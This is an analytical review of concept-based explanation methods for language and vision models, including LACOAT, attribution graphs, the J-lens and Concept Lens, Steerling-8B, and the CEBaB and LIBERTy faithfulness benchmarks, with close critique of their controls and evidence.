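*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) presents LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), a method for explaining single predictions. The paper's example is the word "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Highlighting "trump" shows that the word mattered but not which sense the model used. LACOAT tries to show the sense by finding other words that the model represents in a similar way.

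It has four modules:

1. **ConceptDiscoverer** runs the training texts through the model and records the activations for each word in its context, using up to 20 occurrences of each word. It then groups similar activations into 400 or 600 clusters. "Trump" the verb and "Trump" the surname can end up in different clusters.
2. **PredictionAttributor** runs Integrated Gradients on the text to be explained and selects the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total attribution.
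3. **ConceptMapper** takes the activations of each selected token and uses a simple classifier to assign them to one of the clusters.
4. **PlausiFyer** gives the text and the cluster to ChatGPT and asks what they have in common.

LACOAT starts with a highlight and adds words or sentences from the training data, which need not appear in the input. At the middle layer of one sentiment model, for example, the cluster for the top-scoring word in a negative review consisted of negative adjectives and adverbs.

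At the last layer of the sentiment models, the highest-scoring token is usually a special one that represents the whole text. The classifier predicts from this token's activations. The token's cluster consists of whole training sentences, and the user sees five of them, chosen at random. These sentences could convey an abstract property that no word in the review names, such as a sarcastic tone.

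In one case, a model labelled a harmless comment containing religious terms "toxic". The cluster contained insults, and ChatGPT's summary mentioned religion and culture. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate religion with abuse. The cluster doesn't establish this, but one could test it by replacing the religious terms in many harmless comments.

Because LACOAT starts from Integrated Gradients, it shares one of its limits and only looks up clusters for tokens that are in the text. If the shop's model were a language model, LACOAT could explain "arrived" by a cluster of delivery words, but it would have no token from which to look up "refund".

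Assigning examples to clusters also introduces errors. At the last layer of RoBERTa, one of the language models in the study, ConceptMapper put held-out examples from the sentiment data in the right cluster 71% of the time. The right cluster was among its top five choices 96% of the time, so many of the errors may be between similar clusters.

### Subtracting a cluster

Yu and colleagues tested faithfulness by ablation. They averaged the activations in the cluster LACOAT had chosen, subtracted that average from the whole-text token at RoBERTa's last layer, and let the model finish its prediction. For comparison, they repeated the subtraction with each of five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results. The three tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic comments, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither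 (inference).

| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the cluster | Labels flipped by the cluster | Labels flipped by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The model clearly uses something in the cluster vectors, but it may be nothing more specific than the label. In 380 of the sentiment model's 400 last-layer clusters (95%), over 90% of each cluster's members came from reviews with the same label. Subtracting the average of a cluster of positive reviews may therefore remove only "positive", which would change the prediction even if the cluster's more specific theme, such as praise for the acting, had played no part.

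The subtraction may also remove too much. A cluster's average contains everything its members have in common, so subtracting it leaves little of a review near the cluster's centre. In the two tasks with two labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, as one might expect if most of the useful information was lost.

Random vectors are a weak control for this. RoBERTa's activations at each token have 768 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random vector typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, so it will almost always miss whatever the model relies on. A stronger control would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label, or the average of all reviews with that label. If subtracting either average flipped as many predictions, LACOAT's choice of cluster would have added nothing.

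In the inference task, 82% of the clusters belonged to one class, yet subtracting them flipped few labels, which doesn't fit the simplest version of this objection. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts, so the model can still reach the same answer after one is removed. This is plausible, but it would mean that the single cluster LACOAT identifies is a poor explanation of most inference predictions.

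The ablation also doesn't show that LACOAT is more faithful than highlighting, because the researchers didn't test highlights the same way. A fair comparison isn't obvious, because the highlight at the last layer is often the whole-text token, and removing all of that would leave the model with nothing to classify. One option would be to compare how many labels flip after deleting the input words that Integrated Gradients highlights with how many flip after removing a cluster at an earlier layer, using suitable random controls for both.

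The ablation also tests only the cluster's average. Users see five sentences or a list of words, along with ChatGPT's description, and the ablation can't show whether any of these conveys what the average contains.

### What the raters thought of LACOAT

Yu and colleagues asked four people to compare LACOAT with Integrated Gradients and COCKATIEL, another method that finds concepts in text models. Each person saw 100 texts and scored each explanation from 1 (very useful for understanding the prediction) to 3 (not useful).

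When the four raters' scores were averaged, LACOAT did at least as well as both rivals on 89% of the texts. For individual raters, the figure ranged from 72% to 87%. Ties count in LACOAT's favour, so the 89% includes texts on which all three methods got the same score. A single rater scoring at random would put LACOAT level or ahead on 52% of the texts. The result therefore favours LACOAT, but by less than 89% suggests, and it is hard to know how much less without the number of outright wins.

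Agreement between the raters and the averaged ranking was fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The raters also saw explanations from three layers for LACOAT but from only one layer for each other method. Yu and colleagues chose what they considered the best setting for each method, which is reasonable for comparing the methods as people would use them, but it doesn't show whether the raters preferred the concepts or just the extra information.

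In a separate study of 50 texts, people found LACOAT's clusters helpful more often than ChatGPT's descriptions of them. By majority judgement, the cluster helped people understand the prediction for 44 texts and made no difference for the other 6. The description helped for only 17 texts, and people considered it accurate for only 22. It helped for 1 of the 22 texts the model misclassified. ChatGPT often wrote that the text and the cluster were unrelated, which could have been a useful warning, but most raters found it unhelpful.

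These ratings are all opinions about usefulness. Nobody had to predict what the model would do with a new text or find an error in it, so the ratings may partly reflect plausibility. PlausiFyer's behaviour is a reason for caution, because when the researchers also gave ChatGPT the model's predicted label, it wrote an explanation connecting the text, the cluster and the label even when the label was wrong. They therefore left the label out.

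### Sets of concepts that secure or flip a prediction

Removing concepts one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Suppose a network labels a photograph "ship" if it detects either a harbour or the sea. If a photograph contains both, removing either concept alone doesn't change the label, so testing them separately would suggest that neither matters.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts instead. They define two kinds:

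- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction when all the other concepts are erased.
- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction when all the others stay.

In the ship example, "harbour" and "sea" are each an abductive explanation, and the two together form a contrastive one.

The concepts come from a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words. The researchers find a direction for each word by averaging the representations that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gives to several captions mentioning the concept. They also fit a linear map between CLIP's representation space and that of the classifier being explained, so they can erase a concept in CLIP's space and map the result back to the classifier's.

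One of their three ways to erase concepts is to remove only the part of the activation that lies along the concept's direction. If $z$ is the activation and $c$ is a concept vector of length 1, the simplest case, with just one concept in the vocabulary, is

$$r=z-(c\cdot z)\,c$$

The amount removed here depends on how strongly the concept is present in the image, whereas LACOAT's ablation subtracts the same average regardless of how strongly the text matches it. With a larger vocabulary, a longer version of the formula keeps the strengths of the remaining concepts unchanged.

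A concept's strength can also be negative, which roughly means that the image is less like the concept than an average image is. Erasing such a concept sets its strength to zero, which moves the image towards the concept. One contrastive explanation for "ship" combined the presence of a bay with a negative strength for "countryside". An explanation can therefore include something the image lacks, as long as the vocabulary has a word for it.

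There are about $10^{45}$ subsets of 150 concepts, too many to check, so Canizales and colleagues assume that once a set of concepts gives the original prediction, restoring another concept never changes that prediction. They can then check each candidate set by running the final part of the network once. They report evidence for this assumption, but the assumption fails whenever a concept in the image counts strongly enough against the predicted label. If the photograph of a ship also contains a forest, restoring the forest might change the prediction from "ship" to "deer". The guarantee that a set is sufficient and minimal therefore holds only if the assumption does.

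### Ten thousand explanations for one image

Canizales and colleagues ran the method on five image classifiers. In each of the four cases they discuss in detail, such as correctly classified photographs of cats, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than longer ones. But the researchers had first excluded images whose original prediction changed even when the entire vocabulary was kept, so the coverage figures omit these failures.

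Each explanation passes its test by design, as CEM's pertinent negatives do. It is harder to say why a user should read one explanation rather than another. For satellite images of lakes that one network had labelled "pasture", one combination of search and erasure methods found an average of over 10,000 abductive explanations per image. Ranking them by how many images they cover gives a short list, but an explanation that covers few images could still matter for the image the user cares about.

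Some of the highest-ranked sets make little sense. "Fairy" was sufficient by itself for many satellite images of annual crops, and one set for "ship" was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". CLIP itself was the classifier here, so errors in mapping another network to CLIP can't be the cause. Either CLIP uses features that it associates with sausages, or the direction for "sausage" also represents something that ships have, much as the vector for "CEO" seems to include pinstripes.

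The test's result also depends on how the researchers erase a concept. One method first rebuilds each activation from a small number of concepts. On one type of network, this step often changed the prediction before the researchers had erased anything, so they stopped using the method on those networks. They have tested only image classifiers so far and plan to extend the approach to language models.

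An alternative is to change the concept in the image itself. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine the classifier with a causal model of how concepts affect each other and a generator that turns concepts into images. They then ask how likely it is that adding a concept would produce a certain label in cases that currently have neither:

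$$P\bigl(\hat y_{\text{do}(z=1)}=1\mid \hat y=0,\;z=0\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the concept is present, $\hat y$ is 1 if the classifier gives the label, and "do" means setting the concept directly rather than observing it. For a face classifier, one could ask how often adding glasses would change the label. This method erases nothing from the activations, but the answer depends on the causal model and the generator. If the generator also made faces look older whenever it added glasses, the measured effect of glasses would include the effect of age.

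## Unstated steps in language models, tested by swapping them

Language models allow a more specific test than erasing a concept and seeing whether the label changes. If a model reaches its answer through an unstated fact, replacing that fact with another should change the answer to match.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An input highlight could mark "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt. It also could not show whether the model took both steps or had memorised a similar sentence, since the answer would depend on the same words either way.

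### Building an attribution graph

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a map of influence between neurons would be hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues instead build an attribution graph:

1. They train a "replacement model", in which 30 million sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, do the work of the MLP neurons.
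2. They run the prompt and record where the replacement model's activations differ from the original's. These differences go into the graph as "error nodes". The attention patterns come straight from the original model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and delete the ones that contribute little.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand, which gives a single node for "Texas".

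In the finished graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". The graph also has a path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas", so the model seems to use both routes at once. Input attribution would combine the two routes in a single score for "Dallas".

The error nodes correct for every difference between the two models on this prompt, so the corrected replacement model automatically reproduces the original's answer. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so any influence that passes through them remains unexplained. Attention is also unexplained. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it there.

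Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They picked their published examples from these successes, and say that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas example therefore shows that a model can take an unstated step, but not how often models do so.

### From Austin to Sacramento

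The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions by changing activations in the original model. They finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but hardly affected "Texas".

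The researchers found the features for California by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

If the new features had only made Californian words more likely, the model could just as easily have answered "Los Angeles". Because it named the capital, some later part of the computation must have combined the new state with the original request. Swaps to places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but required a stronger intervention.

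Some of the other agreement between graph and model was automatic, because these interventions fix activations up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are bound to change as the graph predicts. After that layer, the prediction can fail if the graph omits a stronger mechanism or includes a route that the original model doesn't have. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

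An unstated step can also be a word that the model hasn't written yet. For a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the rhyme words and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word.

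### Reading hidden activations as words

Attribution graphs take a lot of training and manual work. An easier approach is to translate a hidden activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. A language model scores every token by multiplying its last layer's activation by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this matrix to activations from earlier layers. It works well near the end of the network, but its output is often unreadable at earlier layers because they represent information differently.

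Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, and the derivative measures how a small change to it would affect the last layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average is over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a ranked list of words. The activation tends to make the model say the high-ranking words at some point, although the model may never say them on the current prompt.

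An older method, the tuned lens, also corrects each layer, but its correction is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the unstated step and show the answer.

The J-lens also gives each word a direction in the activations, which makes swaps possible. Let $V=[v_s\;v_t]$ hold the directions for the old word and the new one. The swap is

$$h'=h+V\bigl(\sigma(c)-c\bigr),\qquad c=V^{+}h$$

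where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of the two words in the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 and 5 after the swap, and everything else stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The researchers repeated this kind of test on 50 two-step prompts, choosing each new concept at random from the same category. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's top prediction in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

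These swaps might work only because the direction for "ant" already contains some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer itself. The researchers checked this by also swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. Consistent with this, when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end.

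The J-lens can only show words that are single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate entries that a reader has to put together. The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists relate to each other. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in later layers the researchers can't make sense of some lists.

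### Concepts longer than one token

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the J-lens to phrases. Its example is a prompt asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated step is "black hole". On Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that word alone doesn't distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee".

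Concept Lens works in two stages. In the first, it takes words from the J-lens list as possible first words of a phrase. It then shows the model the original prompt with each of these words and has the model complete the phrase, which produces a set of candidate phrases.

In the second stage, each candidate $C$ gets a vector. Concept Lens puts the candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then states an unrelated fact, that the capital of France is Paris. It records the activations $h_t(C)$ while the model reads the unrelated fact, and subtracts the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each token:

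$$v_C=\sum_t \alpha_t\bigl(h_t(C)-\mu_t\bigr)$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. What remains should mostly represent the concept, because nothing else in the text varies. After a correction for differences between layers, the candidate's score depends on how close its vector's direction is to that of the activation being explained. The same ranking includes single tokens.

The researchers tested this on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that each had a known unstated phrase. The table shows results averaged over the five models. R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that reads early layers better. Template Lens is an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts, which contained 38,400 in this test.

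| Method | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept ranked in the top ten | Top ten if the right concept is supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the failures occur because the right concept was never a candidate. Unlike TCAV, Concept Lens doesn't rely on a user to suggest concepts, but its candidates still omitted the right phrase on more than a third of the prompts, even with R-lens. The test is also lenient in counting a top-ten rank at any of the middle layers as a success. Chance still can't explain the results, since random rankings would succeed on well under 1% of prompts.

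In the first stage, the model sees the original prompt when it completes the phrases, so it could propose "black hole" just by solving the riddle again. A concept's presence among the candidates is therefore weak evidence that it was in the activation, and the remaining evidence has to come from the score. To check the score, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted the activation from a paired prompt with a different unstated phrase. The ranking shifted towards the other phrase, as it should if the score depends on the activation.

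Some of the phrases that Concept Lens finds describe abstract properties. In one pair of conversations, the same words were sarcastic in the first and sincere in the second, and "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the first and 4,930th in the second. None of the highlights for "Great movie for a great nap!" could represent this kind of property. In another pair, the model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one, but "contradiction between the statements" ranked highly only for the contradictory one. These examples are hand-picked, and a high rank doesn't show that the model used the property in its reply.

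For the unstated phrases, the researchers did run swaps. They paired prompts that asked the same thing about two concepts and replaced one concept's vector with the other's. These are the results on the models where swaps with the J-lens version worked best and worst:

| Change to the activation | Llama-3.3-70B: new answer in top ten | Llama-3.3-70B: old answer in top ten | Qwen3.6-27B: new answer in top ten | Qwen3.6-27B: old answer in top ten |
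|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove old concept, add new one | 60.2% | 3.8% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Only add new concept | 58.0% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 48.7% |
| Only remove old concept | 5.4% | 41.7% | 4.8% | 43.2% |
| Swap using Template Lens vectors | 16.8% | 41.0% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| Random direction | 1.7% | 92.7% | 4.8% | 96.8% |

Random directions are a weak control here, as they were for LACOAT. The weakness matters less here because this test requires a particular new answer, which general damage to the activation would rarely produce, while LACOAT's test counted any change of label. The new answer only has to reach the top ten, which is easier than becoming the first choice, as Gurnee and colleagues required. The two sets of percentages therefore aren't comparable.

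### A model trained to use named concepts

Guide Labs objects in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that all such methods look for recognisable concepts in models not trained to use them. Its alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model built to attribute its output to input tokens, concepts and training data. Guide Labs itself ran the tests of the model.

Steerling-8B uses Integrated Gradients for input attribution, with a special "masked" token as the baseline. This token appears constantly in training, because the model learns to write by filling in masked tokens. This answers the usual objection that baselines are unlike anything in the training data.

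For concepts, Guide Labs first labelled its training text with a library of over 33,000. Between the model's last layer and its output, it then inserted a module that rewrites the activation as

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

Each $K_i$ is the direction for a named concept, and $k_i$ is its strength. The $U_j$ are directions for unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output scores are a linear function of $\bar h$, so the score for a word such as "Austin" splits exactly into a contribution from each concept plus one from $\varepsilon$.

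This exactness applies only to the final step. If the model used "Texas" in an earlier layer and had only "state capitals" left at the end, "Texas" would be missing from the sum. Guide Labs doesn't claim that the layers before the module are understandable.

For training data, the system searches about 11 billion passages for those with representations most similar to the output. The company says this finds similar text, not the text that caused the output. A passage about Austin could rank at the top even if the model learned the fact from a different passage.

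In the company's tests, concepts supplied 87.6% of the total contribution to the output, measured before the model's final training to follow instructions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber named ones three to one. A language model also rated how well the names matched the words each concept promotes, at an average of 3.77 out of 5. In a separate study, people rated the library's machine-written names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). They compared the names with lists of typical words, so their ratings don't measure how the model uses the library.

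Guide Labs also tried steering, or adding a concept's direction to the activations while the model writes. An early version of the model expressed the concept more strongly when steered than when prompted to write about it (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing was worse (0.97 against 1.59). Some rarer concepts never became active at any steering strength. The company then trained the model to respond to injected concepts, which raised the steering scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for writing quality. Because the training directly rewarded this response, the improvement is weak evidence about what the concepts do without steering.

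Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Guide Labs points out that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and four of the five comparison models scored between 37.4% and 55.4%.

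### What a successful swap proves

A swap that changes "Austin" to "Sacramento" shows that the altered activations are enough to redirect the answer, but not how much the original answer depended on "Texas", because the shortcut from "Dallas" might have produced "Austin" anyway. Removing concepts tests that dependence more directly. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens words at each token across many layers, excluding words the model was about to say, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected. This is good evidence that two-step answers depend on something in those directions, although removing ten words at once can't show which of them mattered.

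A successful swap also leaves some doubt about whether the concept is named accurately. A direction labelled "Texas" might represent the state, Texan cities, or only the link to Austin, and the answer "Sacramento" would fit all three. Guide Labs describes the same problem with its own labels. If a variable called "sports" also carried information about gender, the model's concept scores would still correctly predict the effect of changing that variable, but its name would be misleading.

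Asking several questions about the same concept helps narrow this down. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" direction for the "China" one in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. Swapping a direction that represented only Paris would not have changed all three. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was done at double strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may not use the concept for that question, or may use it in a form that the J-lens direction doesn't match.

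A concept can also appear in the J-lens without the model using it for the task. When Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model was asked to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Someone reading only the J-lens list would have assumed that "Spanish" mattered equally in all four tasks.

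A word's absence from the J-lens list is also poor evidence that the model isn't using the information. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the list, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with the directions for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

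The Template Lens results support the same conclusion. On Llama-3.3-70B, its vectors were almost as good as Concept Lens vectors for recognising a concept that someone had supplied (80.8% against 83.3%), but swapping them produced the new answer much less often (16.8% against 60.2%). Poorly chosen swap strengths might explain part of that gap. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference within a single vector. They averaged the activations for each unstated concept and split the result into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-lens directions in later layers.

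## Concept explanations scored against measured effects

Swapping vectors inside a model shows what a direction does, but the direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the concept in the text itself, where anyone can read the change. They then measure how much the model's output changes and compare that with an explanation's estimate of the concept's effect.

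### A small example

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and gives 4.6 stars to "Excellent lobster and a friendly waiter". An editor makes only the food bad ("Terrible lobster, but a friendly waiter"), and the output falls to 2.8. She goes back to the original, makes only the service bad ("Excellent lobster, but a rude waiter"), and the output is 3.8. Two explanations claim to know these effects in advance:

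| | Food turns bad | Service turns bad | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | −1.8 | −0.8 | |
| Explanation A | −1.2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Explanation B | −3.6 | −1.6 | 1.3 |

Explanation A has the smaller error, but it wrongly implies that service affects this model's output more than food does. Explanation B doubles both effects but ranks them correctly. A is therefore better for forecasting ratings, while someone who wants to know which concept has the larger effect would prefer B.

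In general, let $f$ be the model, $x$ a text, $x'$ the same text with concept $C$ changed from $c$ to $c'$, and $E$ the effect that the explanation claims. The error is

$$\text{Dist}\bigl(f(x')-f(x),\;E(x,\,c\to c')\bigr)$$

averaged over many pairs of texts. A real classifier outputs a probability for each label, so each effect is a list of numbers. The distance can compare the direction of the two lists, their overall size, or both.

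### CEBaB and its human editors

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, which they believed was the first large benchmark of this kind made from real text. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, while keeping the rest the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

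When an edit changed the food from bad to good, the rating from a classifier based on the language model BERT rose by an average of 1.90 stars, and human ratings rose by 1.84. For service, the classifier's rating rose by 1.42 stars, but human ratings rose by only 0.98. An explanation that put the effect of service at 0.98 stars might sound right to people, but it would be less faithful to the classifier than one that put it at 1.42.

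Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of making the food bad, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same labels for everything else, runs the model on both reviews, and takes the difference between the outputs. Only two of the six methods matched the baseline on any of the three distances. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, the concept-scoring methods described earlier, did little or no better than random guessing at the direction of the effect.

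The comparison is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the baseline is given the concept's new value and those two methods aren't. TCAV gives the same score whether an edit changes a review's description of the food from good to bad or deletes every mention of food. The researchers also had to adapt both methods to score single reviews. The result is a good reason not to read a TCAV score as the size of an effect, but it doesn't show how well TCAV does what it was designed to do.

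The measured effects are themselves approximate. In 176 cases, two people independently made the same change to the same review, and most of the resulting pairs had ratings within one star of each other. That is good agreement for people, but one star is more than the average effect of the noise concept on the classifier (0.75 stars).

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) later reported the best scores on the benchmark, using a second model trained to imitate the first. In one version, the second model takes the original review plus a token that stands for a change, such as "service becomes bad", and learns to output what the first model would output for the edited review. This predicts effects well, but the prediction comes from another neural network. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the first model with the second, because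 it does the original task about equally well.

### LIBERTy and its structural counterfactuals

Human edits are expensive, and restaurant reviews are short and involve few concepts. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generate the texts from a set of equations, so they can calculate what else would have been different if one concept had changed.

One of their datasets consists of interviews with nurses. Each nurse's department depends on gender, race and some random noise $\varepsilon$:

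$$\text{department}=\text{round}(0.5\times\text{gender}+0.4\times\text{race}+0.4+\varepsilon)$$

For an African American man (race 0, gender 1) with noise of 0.7, the formula gives 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatric care. To create the counterfactual, the system keeps the noise at 0.7 and sets gender to 0, for a woman. The formula now gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The system uses the same method to update any other concepts that depend on gender.

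GPT-4o then writes an interview from each list of concept values. Both interviews use the same template and invented personal details, and the researchers turn off randomness in the model's word choice. The second interview is a structural counterfactual, meaning the text this process would have produced if the nurse had been a woman.

There are three datasets, with texts of about 310 to 350 words:

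| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or flu | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three grades | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only written instructions. They tested eight explanation methods:

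- Five matching methods work like the CEBaB baseline. They find existing texts with the new concept value that otherwise resemble the original, and compare the model's outputs. Two of them judge resemblance by predicted concept values and three by a network's representation of the text.
- In counterfactual generation, another language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) rewrites the text to change the concept.
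- LEACE removes the linear trace of a concept from the activations. The researchers used it only for symptoms, because it is unclear what removing someone's gender or age would mean.
- ConceptSHAP, applied to TCAV's concept vectors, ranks concepts for a whole dataset.

The benchmark reports two scores. The error is the average of the same three distances as in CEBaB. Order-faithfulness takes two possible changes to one text and checks, label by label, whether the explanation is right about which change would raise the label's probability more. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so 0.5 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for single texts:

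| Method | Error, all models | Order, all models | Error on DeBERTa | Error on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence representations | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
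| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

("Untrained" here means without training on the task.)

The best method scores about halfway between chance and perfect on order. Its lead over the other methods also depends on which model it is explaining. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task, so when it explains DeBERTa, it uses a closely related model. Its lead is small on GPT-4o, and on Llama its average error is 0.41, compared with 0.42 for matching with general sentence representations.

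Matching also explains little in the ordinary sense, because it predicts how much the output would change but not how the model produces that change.

### Why rewriting did badly

Earlier work on CEBaB found that rewriting by a language model beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models edit text much as people do, and people wrote the reference edits. In LIBERTy, the reference comes from the equations, which Gemini is not given.

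The two benchmarks therefore measure different things. CEBaB's editors tried to keep every other aspect fixed, while LIBERTy lets a change to one concept alter the concepts that depend on it. If a model used the nurse's department but not gender, LIBERTy could still record an effect of gender, because changing the gender can change the department. This is a legitimate way to define an effect, but an explanation that correctly showed the model not using gender would score lower. The difference can't fully explain why rewriting did badly, because the two methods that match on concepts also try to hold the other concepts fixed, and they did better.

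The prompt seems to have mattered less. The researchers tried four prompts on the CV dataset and chose one that lists which concepts may change and which must not. They call it the best of the four, though another prompt has a slightly lower error in their table (0.54 against 0.57). Both errors are far higher than that of the best matching method.

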